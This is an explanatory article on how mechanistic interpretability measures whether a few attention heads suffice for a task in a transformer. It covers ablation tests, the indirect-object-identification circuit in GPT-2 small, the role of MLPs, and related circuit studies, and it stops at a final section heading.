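# How much of a transformer's task performance a few attention heads can recover, and how that is measured

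## Attention heads, MLPs and the idea of testing a part of a model alone

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which people examine and alter the numbers inside such a network to work out how it computes its outputs. They often ask whether a particular ability, such as completing a sentence with the right name, depends on the whole network or on a small part of it. To test this, they leave a chosen part running, overwrite the output of the rest, and measure how much of the ability remains. In many of these experiments, the chosen part is a set of attention heads. A small language model has about a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands.

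### From text to a prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own. The difference between two logits is more useful because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. For example, if the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and the logit for "Paris" is 3 points above the logit for "Rome", the model assigns "Paris" about twenty times the probability of "Rome". Many of the experiments use the logit difference between the right answer and a specific wrong answer as their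 score.

Inside the model, each token is a vector, or list of numbers. The basic model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used 512 numbers per token. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Every head and MLP takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

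### Only heads move information between positions

An attention head computes a vector called the query at the position it is updating. It also computes two more vectors, a key and a value, at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the position it is updating. In the example, a head at "of" could put most of its weight on "Tower" and copy information about the landmark to the position where the model must produce its answer.

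Unlike an attention head, an MLP reads only the vector at one position. It expands that vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design), applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting all negative numbers to zero, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that the model applies this block to each position "separately and identically". The MLP at "of" therefore uses only what the residual stream holds at "of".

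In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed a transformer with no layers, and therefore no attention heads. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding MLPs without heads would allow a more elaborate calculation, but still only from the current token and perhaps its position. At the end of the example prompt, such a model would be predicting from the word "of" and perhaps its place in the sentence, without any information about the Eiffel Tower.

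A head's depth also limits what information it can use. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head in the third layer can draw only on what earlier positions hold at that same depth. If a later layer computes something about "Tower", the third-layer head at "of" cannot use it.

Current models have changed both kinds of component but kept this division. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, a router picks a few of many small MLPs for each token, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that attention still moves information between positions in these models. The functions that heads and MLPs perform are less strictly divided. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes heads as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts.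 According to Elhage and colleagues, MLPs contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Explaining a behaviour only in terms of attention heads leaves most of the model undescribed. Suppose that MLPs at the position of "Tower" turn the landmark's name into facts about it, including its city, and that a few heads later copy the city to the position of "of". A test that kept only those heads and left every MLP running could recover the full score, even though the MLPs supplied the city.

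### Why addition makes the test possible

Elhage and colleagues showed that the output of an attention layer is the sum of a separate contribution from each head. Textbooks describe joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, which is the same calculation as giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding up the results. The residual stream at any point is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs.

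Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one head's output and leave the other terms unchanged. If the stream holds x + a + b, where a and b come from two heads, the experimenter can replace b with another vector b* and run the rest of the model on x + a + b*. Every later component still receives an input of the right shape.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) also writes the logits as a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. Each component therefore contributes directly to the answer. It usually also contributes indirectly, because later heads and MLPs take its output as part of their input. Overwriting a head in an early layer thus changes much more than one term of the sum, and the MLPs after it still run, but on altered input.

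Treating the residual stream as a sum of separate contributions is a slight simplification, because the model rescales the vector to a standard size before each component uses it. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so overwriting one term can somewhat change how much the others count. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a variable reweighting of the contributions, which keeps the sum usable but makes comparisons between layers less exact.

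### Circuits, complements and the basic test

Components often do together what none of them could do alone. The standard example is a pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Zelda Quill" and later "Zelda" again, a head in one layer records at the position of "Quill" that the preceding token was "Zelda". At the second "Zelda", a head in a later layer attends to that position and copies "Quill" from it as the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs in small transformers they trained without MLPs, and they report similar heads in large models.

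A pair like this is a simple circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers propose as responsible for a behaviour. Everything of the same kind outside the circuit is its complement. If the candidates are attention heads, the complement is all the other heads, and the MLPs are in neither group. Ablation means overwriting a component's output during a run so that it no longer carries information about the input. The replacement may be zeros, an average, or the component's output on another prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit's output as what the model produces when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

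With these terms the basic test has four steps.

1. Choose a task and a score. The task is a set of prompts that call for the behaviour, and the score might be the average logit difference.
2. Choose the components to keep.
3. Run the model on the prompts while overwriting the complement.
4. Compare the score with that of the intact model.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe essentially this procedure as the current way to judge a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues call the resulting ratio sufficiency:

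sufficiency = (score with the complement overwritten) ÷ (score of the intact model)

If the intact model's logit difference averages 3.0 on landmark prompts, and it averages 2.4 when all but ten heads are overwritten, those ten heads recover 80% of the logit difference.

During this test, the model still uses the token vectors, the final conversion to logits and, in many experiments, all the MLPs as usual. "Ten heads recover 80%" therefore means that ten heads recover 80% together with everything else the experimenter did not overwrite.

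### The reverse test

The other obvious experiment is to overwrite the circuit, leave the complement running, and watch performance fall. Barez and colleagues score it as the share of performance lost:

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit overwritten) ÷ (score of the intact model)

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) surveys ablation methods and compares two tests of a circuit. Overwriting the rest of the model should maintain performance, and overwriting the circuit should destroy it. Each test also has a reverse version that starts from a different prompt. For example, an experimenter can run the model on a sentence about the Colosseum, replace the circuit's values with those from the Eiffel Tower run, and check whether the model answers "Paris".

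The keep test and the removal test can disagree completely, so a high score on one doesn't let us predict the result of the other. Suppose two heads each copy the city to the last position, and either one is enough. Keeping the first and overwriting the second preserves the score, so the first head looks sufficient. Removing the first head also preserves the score, because the second still copies the city, so the first looks unnecessary. The pair that continues "Zelda Quill" gives the opposite pattern. Removing the later head ruins the prediction, but keeping only that head also fails, because without the earlier head nothing marks the position the later head needs to find.

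### Head pruning in 2019

Removing heads is an older practice, first used mostly to make models smaller and faster. Ferrando and colleagues trace the study of component importance in transformers to two papers from 2019. One of them, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), remains a useful reference because it tried removing heads in several ways.

Michel and colleagues removed attention heads from two trained models by replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, without retraining the models afterward. The first model translated English into French. Its encoder, which processes the English sentence, and its decoder, which produces the French one, each had six layers, with 16 heads in every attention block. The second was BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

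They first removed one head at a time. Of the 96 heads that the encoder uses to relate English words to one another, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in 4 of those cases quality improved. Next they removed all but one head from a single layer, leaving the other layers whole. One head was enough for most layers, and in BERT no layer showed a significant loss. The main exception was the last layer of the attention that links the French output to the English input, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by at least 13.5 points. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the intact model scored about 36.

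Those figures somewhat overstate how well the remaining heads perform, because Michel and colleagues picked the best head in each layer using the same data on which they reported the result. When they picked it on separate data, one head was still enough in every layer of BERT, but in only half of the translation model's layers.

Finally, they removed heads from across the model in steps of 10%, starting with those to which the model's error was least sensitive. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance suffered noticeably, but removing more made performance drop sharply. On one easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, BERT could lose up to 60%.

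These results made it plausible that a model can do without much of its attention on a given task, but they do not show that a few heads perform the task. Pruning 40% of BERT's heads is the same experiment as keeping the other 60%, so it counts as a successful keep test. But it keeps about 86 of the 144 heads and every MLP, so it barely narrows down which parts of the model perform the task.

The single-head results are even weaker evidence of where the model performs a task, though they sound stronger. When BERT's fifth layer was reduced to one head, the other eleven layers were intact. The result shows that one head was enough for that layer, not that it judged by itself whether one sentence follows from another. Experiments that remove one head at a time can also miss heads that contribute to the answer in the intact model, because other heads can make up for their absence. Most heads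 could be removed individually but far fewer could be removed together, which suggests that many were compensating for one another.

BLEU also averages over thousands of varied sentences, so removing a head that handles one uncommon construction could leave the score almost unchanged. To claim that a particular set of heads performs a task, researchers need a task narrow enough to have a definite mechanism, and they need to overwrite most of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. They kept 26 heads, overwrote the rest, and tested the model on sentences in which it must name the person who receives an object.

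## A worked case: 26 heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues named their task indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John is the giver, and Mary is the recipient, or indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled at random with English first names from a list of 100 and with common words for places and objects. Each template has two versions, one that mentions the recipient first, as in this example, and one that mentions the giver first. Every inserted word is a single token, so a given position holds the same kind of word in all sentences from one template.

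GPT-2 small is good at this task. Over 100,000 prompts, the recipient's logit exceeded the giver's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 means that the recipient is about 35 times as probable as the giver. However, the recipient's probability averaged only 49%, because most of the remaining probability went to other tokens. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a model that gave both a tiny probability could still score well.

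The model's few errors cluster on particular names. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran all of the roughly 9 million prompts that the giver-first templates allow, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 1.35% of them. With Lisa as the giver and Katie as the recipient, the logit difference averaged about 0.02, which is almost no preference.

### An algorithm and seven classes of heads

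Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure, and they sort these heads into seven classes. A head's usual label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. The table shows where each class works, using the words of the example prompt.

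| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
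| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | Several copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

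The previous token and induction heads form the same kind of pair that continues "Zelda Quill", but this circuit uses the induction head's output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

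To find these heads, Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward. Simply overwriting one head would not have shown which later heads depend on it, because the change alters the input of everything downstream. They therefore developed path patching, which changes only what one head passes to a chosen target. The target can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of later heads. The method works like this:

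1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and on a matching prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". Store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the ordinary prompt again, but give the head under study its output from the three-name run. Hold all other heads at their stored outputs from the ordinary run, and record the value that results at the target.
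3. Run the ordinary prompt a last time, insert the recorded value at the target, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. In the second step of path patching, the other heads stay fixed but the MLPs recompute. An effect they call direct can therefore pass through several MLPs between one head and another, and they attribute all of it to the first head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later presented the technique as a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located in a model.

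When the target was the output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three put an average of 59% of their attention on the recipient's name, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this by calculating what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens these heads promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. The same calculation with the sign reversed gave 98% for the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

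Patching the name movers' queries showed that four S-inhibition heads make them attend to "Mary" rather than "John" (the S stands for subject, the giver in these sentences). When those four carried information from a three-name prompt, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from altered prompts, and found that the position matters more than the name. When the names were random but the positions were right, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the positional signal pointed to "Mary" instead of "John", the difference fell to −0.99, meaning the model preferred the wrong name.

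The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Patching their values identified heads 0.1 and 3.0, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend to "went". Altering the position signal in these early heads' outputs lowered the score at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching the keys of the induction heads then identified the two previous token heads. The circuit also includes three heads with blurrier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) because they affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

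Wang and colleagues added the backup name movers to the circuit last, after knocking out the three name movers and seeing other heads take over. They kept eight of these heads, using a 2% threshold that they describe as arbitrary, so the circuit's boundary is partly a matter of judgment. Their abstract on the conference's website counts 28 heads instead of 26.

The proposed algorithm can also be tested without examining the model's internals. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions the recipient again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands over the object. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of the resulting passages, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone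 did not cause the errors. The result only partly supports the proposed algorithm, because a model that strictly followed the three steps would discard both names and have to guess, whereas GPT-2 small still preferred the right name in 77% of the passages that repeated the recipient's name.

### What the test kept and what it overwrote

Path patching shows which heads influence the answer, but not whether those heads are enough to produce it. Wang and colleagues tested this by running the keep test on ordinary two-name prompts. They overwrote the 118 heads outside the circuit at every position, and the 26 circuit heads at every position except the one where each has its role in the circuit. For example, they left head 9.9 alone at the final "to" but overwrote it at "store".

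Wang and colleagues always replaced a head's output at a given position with its mean output at that position over three-name prompts made from the same template. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang's team used about seven such prompts per template. Averaging within a template matters because the fifth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another, and a mean over both would obscure the sentence's grammar.

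Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, the layer norms (which rescale the residual stream) and the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors) untouched. The kept heads and the MLPs computed new outputs from a residual stream that now contained the averages, rather than reusing their outputs from the intact model. At the second "John", for instance, all twelve MLPs still processed the vector for "John", together with whatever the duplicate token and induction heads added there. The test therefore measures what 26 heads and twelve MLPs can do together. Wang and colleagues found that the model fails at the task if all its MLPs except the first are removed.

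### Why the averages came from three-name prompts

Averaging a head's output over many prompts removes what varies among them and keeps what they share. At the final "to", a name mover normally writes "Mary" into the residual stream. Averaged over prompts with different names, its output no longer favours Mary, but it can still indicate that the next word should be a name. The averages therefore help the circuit perform the task. As Miller and colleagues point out, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name once it is due to produce one, but not how it determines that a name is due.

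Replacing a duplicate token head's output with its average over two-name prompts would have removed only part of the head's contribution. In every such prompt, the name at the second "John" position has occurred before, so the head always signals a repeat there, and the average would preserve that signal. No name repeats in three-name prompts, so their average keeps the grammar of the template without the information about duplication that the proposed algorithm depends on.

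Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how much the choice of comparison prompt can affect which heads are found. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on another prompt and ranked all 144 heads by how far the logit difference fell. With three-name prompts, head 5.5, an induction head, came second, and all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads were in the top 26. With prompts that only swapped the two names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. This fits what Wang and colleagues had found about the position signal. Swapping the names changes who the giver is but leaves the repeated name in the same two places, so a head's signal about those positions stays the same.

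### 18% of the heads or 1.1% of the pairs

The circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues report its size as 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position. A sentence of 16 tokens, a typical length for their templates, has 144 × 16 = 2,304 such pairs, and the circuit uses 26 of them.

The 1.1% figure matches the test, which kept each head at a single position and overwrote it at all the others. This is stricter than letting the 26 heads run throughout the sentence. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) re-tests the circuit and lists the same arrangement of one position per head.

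The 1.1% figure is a share of head-position pairs, not of the whole model, and it depends on the length of the sentence. With 32 tokens, the same 26 heads would make up about 0.6% of the pairs. The figure also doesn't count the MLPs, all of which run at every position during the test. The share of heads, 18%, is the fairer number to compare with experiments that keep heads at all positions.

### The 87% result and a smaller circuit that came closer

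Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) for that of the circuit, and they measure faithfulness by the gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The full model's average logit difference, F(M), is 3.56. The circuit's is about 3.10, or 87% of that. A logit difference of 3.10 makes the right name about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for 3.56.

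That is a strong result for a test that overwrites nearly 99% of the head outputs. Random noise in the residual stream would not favor the right name, so the 26 heads evidently carry the information about who gave the drink and who should receive it. The result is weaker evidence that these 26 are the right heads, because Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, which they call naive, and it matched the full model more closely. It has 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than the gap for the 26 heads.

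The naive circuit leaves out both heads that help and heads that hurt, and these omissions can cancel out. In the removal experiments in the paper's appendix, the intact circuit starts at 2.62, which would be 74% of the full model's 3.56 and is well below the 3.10 of the main result. Removing the two negative name movers raises it to 4.07, above the full model. Removing induction head 5.9 as well lowers it to 3.33. A researcher who cared only about getting close to 3.56 would prefer this circuit of 23 heads to the original 26, even though it leaves out three heads that affect the answer.

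A circuit can therefore closely match the model's average score and still be missing components. Wang and colleagues drew this conclusion and added further tests that made it easier to see that the naive circuit was incomplete. The comparison also means that a higher score, say 97% rather than 87%, is not by itself a reason to prefer one circuit over another.

Averaging over prompts can also hide mismatches, since the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the share of the logit difference the circuit recovers varies widely from prompt to prompt, with a few extreme outliers, and is consistently higher when the giver is named first.

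The mismatch is largest where GPT-2 small gets the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with their means over three-name prompts, as in the original test, and checked whether the circuit and the full model chose the same name. They agreed on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong; on the other 85% of its errors, the circuit gave the right answer. Because the full model is almost always right, a circuit that always picked the recipient would agree with it on about 99% of all prompts while reproducing none of its mistakes.

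Some of the missing influence comes from heads outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues searched for additions that would reproduce the model's errors and chose 63 more head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

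One of the influences Zhang and colleagues traced was the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the word "bone" should not affect which woman receives it. They replaced the information that the added heads read from the object's position with what those heads would have read if the object were a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors the extension had recovered. The three-step algorithm does not include the object. The original test could not reveal the object's influence through these heads because it averaged over prompts with different objects, which removed that influence.

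## What happens when the MLPs are removed too

The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference with all twelve MLPs running. To find out how much of that result depends on the MLPs, an experimenter has to overwrite the MLPs' outputs as well.

### Three meanings of "attention-only"

The phrase "attention-only" can refer to three different things:

- **A circuit that lists only heads.** The MLPs are live, meaning that they keep running and recompute their outputs from whatever reaches them. The 26-head circuit is of this type.
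- **An ordinary model whose MLPs an experimenter has ablated.** During training, the heads adapted to working alongside MLPs, and those MLPs are now missing.
- **A model trained without MLPs.** The heads had to learn the whole job, as in the small transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied.

A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others. If a model trained without MLPs can name the recipient of a drink, then attention heads can solve that task without MLPs, but the heads in GPT-2 small may still rely on its MLPs to solve it.

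### Varying the heads and the MLPs separately

An experimenter can keep all the heads or only the chosen ones, and can leave the MLPs active or ablate them. The four combinations are shown here with their logit differences on Wang and colleagues' task.

| | All MLPs live | MLPs ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **All 144 heads live** | The intact model: 3.56 | Can the heads do the task without the MLPs? −1.1, with only the first MLP live |
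| **Only the 26 circuit heads live** | Are these heads enough if the MLPs help? 3.10 | Are these heads enough by themselves? No figure |

The usual keep test compares the two entries in the left-hand column. It measures how much the other 118 heads matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of the MLPs, because they run in both cases. Comparing the entries in the top row provides the control for the MLPs. Only the bottom-right combination would support the claim that 26 heads perform the task by themselves.

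### GPT-2 small without its later MLPs

Wang and colleagues report the control for the MLPs in an appendix. They knocked out one MLP at a time, replacing its output with an average over three-name prompts, as they had with the heads. Knocking out any one of the eleven later MLPs made little difference, but knocking out the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the giver's name.

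They then knocked out all eleven later MLPs together and left the first MLP and every head intact. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, which means the wrong name is about three times as likely as the right one.

The 87% figure therefore depends on the MLPs being active. If all 144 heads fail without the later MLPs, 26 of them would probably fail too. Some heads push against the right answer, so removing them could raise the score, but the effect would have to be large to bring it from −1.1 back to 3.10.

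Removing any single later MLP from GPT-2 small has little effect, but removing the later MLPs together has a large one. They may be able to compensate for one another, or each may make a small contribution that only matters in combination. Michel and colleagues found a similar contrast between removing one attention head and removing several.

A model reduced to noise should favour neither name, giving a logit difference near zero. At −1.1, the model still distinguishes the names on average but favours the wrong one. This may be because the giver's name appears twice, so heads that copy names would tend to copy it if they lost the signal that normally steers them away from it. Wang and colleagues did not investigate this.

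One of the paper's authors later ran an experiment somewhat closer to the combination missing from the table. It used causal scrubbing, which replaces everything a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other prompts, separately for each path through the model. When the test allowed all MLPs on every path between the circuit's heads, the logit difference was 1.85, about half that of the intact model. When it allowed only direct connections between those heads, with no MLPs in between, the logit difference fell to 0.83, less than a quarter of the intact model's. This drop only roughly indicates what the MLPs between the heads contribute, because the second version also let more heads and MLPs feed into the circuit's inputs, and the scores varied widely between prompts.

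### Why a failure doesn't show what each MLP does

Ablating many MLPs at once can make a model fail by giving its later layers input unlike anything they received in training, so we can't conclude from the −1.1 alone that each later MLP computes some part of the task.

The residual stream entering the tenth layer is the sum of the original token vector, the outputs of nine layers of heads and the outputs of nine MLPs. If an experimenter replaces one MLP's output with its average, one term of the sum is slightly wrong. If the experimenter replaces eight of the nine, nearly half the terms are averages. Most of the heads that produced the other terms also received altered input, so their outputs are unusual too, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

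Averaging also tends to shrink vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. If the MLP terms shrink, the model's rescaling of the residual stream makes the remaining terms larger than usual. The tenth layer can then receive a mixture that no real sentence would produce.

Miller and colleagues warn that replacing activations with zeros or noise can take a model far outside its usual range, and they consider averages and values from other prompts safer. Wang and colleagues used averages, which makes the problem less severe. But replacing MLP outputs with averages may still change the model drastically when it is done to eleven MLPs at once, even if the change is mild for one.

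Further measurements could help separate the two explanations. An experimenter could check whether the ablated model still predicts a name after "gave a drink to". If its top predictions are unrelated words, the model has probably broken down more generally. The logit difference between two names doesn't measure this. The experimenter could also restore one MLP at a time and see which ones bring the right answer back.

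GPT-2 small's heads do not find the right name without the later MLPs. It is unclear whether those MLPs compute part of the answer or keep the residual stream in a form that the heads can use.

### The first MLP as an extension of the embedding

The first MLP is the only one whose removal alone ruins GPT-2 small's performance. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) call it an "extended embedding", an interpretation they credit to Wang and colleagues.

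In GPT-2 small, the heads of the first layer and then the first MLP add their outputs to a token's embedding before any head in the other eleven layers reads it. On this interpretation, the first MLP turns the vector for "Mary" into the form that later heads use to recognize the name, and does so in much the same way in every sentence. It would then be more like part of the embedding than a step in working out who receives the drink. Replacing its output with an average would make the names harder for all later heads to tell apart.

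This is consistent with how Wang and colleagues checked that the name mover heads copy names. They gave the heads the residual stream just after the first MLP as input, rather than the raw token vector.

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of GPT-2 small, which means they trained the existing model further on new data. In all of these versions, the first MLP was the only one with a major effect on the task. Training on 6,360 sentences of the kind Wang and colleagues used raised the average logit difference to 6.32 after one pass through the data and to 26.83 after 100 passes. They also trained versions on corrupted sentences. In one set, the giver's name replaced the recipient's at the end, and after five passes the logit difference had fallen to −11.06. Retraining the corrupted models on correct sentences restored the original behaviour.

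The first MLP thus keeps its special role both after training that greatly strengthens the behaviour and after training that reverses it. We would expect this if the MLP represents names in general, since every version of the model has to process the names before using them. But a first MLP that did something specific to this task could also remain important throughout. A more direct test would replace the first MLP's output at "Mary" with its output for "Mary" in an unrelated sentence. If the MLP only extends the embedding, the model should still give the right answer.

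Chhabra and colleagues also conclude that the later MLPs contribute very little, before and after fine-tuning. This extends the finding that each matters little individually. It neither conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues' joint knockout nor shows that the fine-tuned models could do without the later MLPs.

### Heads and MLPs in models that write database queries

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) ablated heads and MLPs separately on a more practical task. They fine-tuned three language models to translate requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For instance, "Show me the salary from employees" should become "SELECT salary FROM employees". The hardest requests in these experiments also asked for sorting and summaries such as counts and averages.

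The smallest model has two layers of 16 heads. Harrasse and colleagues chose which heads to keep using edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between components matters. They kept the heads attached to the most important connections, ablated the rest and measured how much accuracy remained. They also tried random sets of heads of a similar size.

| Requests in training | Requests in the test | Heads kept, of 32 | Accuracy recovered | Average for random sets |
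|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 14 | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| With summaries | Simple | 19 | 97.6% | 82.8% |
| With summaries | With sorting | 16 | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| With summaries | With summaries | 18 | 78.3% | 66.7% |

The chosen heads did better than the random ones in every case, so the method found heads that matter. But random sets of about half the heads still recovered between 55% and 83% of the accuracy, so much of the score doesn't depend on finding the right heads. One likely reason is that the MLPs were still active, although these sets are also large enough to include many useful heads by chance.

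Next, Harrasse and colleagues left all the heads intact and ablated the MLPs by replacing their outputs with zeros or with averages over 200 examples. The first layer's MLP played a major role in all the models they tested this way. When the requests included summaries, the second layer's MLP became important too, and average outputs no longer preserved performance. They give no accuracies for these runs in their text, which therefore supports claims about which MLPs matter but not about how much accuracy the heads keep without them.

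Harrasse and colleagues also ran experiments in which the circuit could include MLP neurons as well as heads. (A neuron is one of the numbers in the expanded vector inside an MLP.) They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors into features that are easier to interpret, used them to select components, and set everything else to zero. For the simple requests, the selection contained nine heads and all the MLP neurons from the first layer, and nothing from the second. It recovered 80.6% of the accuracy. This is better evidence that a circuit performs the task by itself, because no unselected MLP was running. It also makes the circuit much bigger than a count of heads would suggest.

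The difference is most striking in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. Counting only heads, Harrasse and colleagues found circuits that kept high accuracy with 3.17% of the heads. When they also counted MLPs, the circuits used 60.71% of the model (one table in the paper gives 69.94%). The task therefore seems to draw on most of the network, although it looks highly concentrated when only heads are counted.

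Edge attribution patching also worked poorly on the larger models. Many of the most important connections involved MLPs, so the method selected few heads, and these recovered only 5–10% of the accuracy. Harrasse and colleagues instead kept the whole layer wherever the method had selected at least one head. In Qwen, the 14 layers kept, out of 24, recovered 71.6%.

Results on Qwen also show that large ablations are hard to interpret. When Harrasse and colleagues ablated the complete output of some layers, both heads and MLPs, accuracy fell to about 20% regardless of how many layers they ablated. If each layer contributed its own part of the task, accuracy should fall further as more layers are ablated, so a drop to the same level each time looks more like a general breakdown of the model.

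### Greater-than, a circuit that includes MLPs

In Wang and colleagues' task, a head can copy the answer from the prompt, but other tasks require an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. A well-known early example is the greater-than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied in GPT-2 small in 2023. The prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a two-digit number greater than 32. Copying "32" would be wrong, so the model has to turn it into a preference for 33 to 99.

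The circuit for this task includes MLPs as well as heads. Chhabra and colleagues, who re-examined it, report that head 9.1 attends strongly to the starting year, passes information to the MLP in the same layer, and also contributes directly to the logits. This is roughly what one would expect, with the head bringing the year to the position where the model must answer and the MLP transforming it. They also fine-tuned the model on the task and measured performance as the probability of acceptable years minus that of years that are too early. The circuit they found after fine-tuning scored 84%, against 95% for the full model.

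Miller and colleagues' survey of ablation methods lists the greater-than circuit as covering both heads and MLPs, and Wang and colleagues' circuit as covering only heads. The two recovery percentages are therefore not comparable. In the greater-than experiments, an MLP could contribute to the recovered performance only if it was in the circuit, while in Wang and colleagues' test every MLP contributed even though none was counted as part of the circuit.

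### Arithmetic with the heads left running

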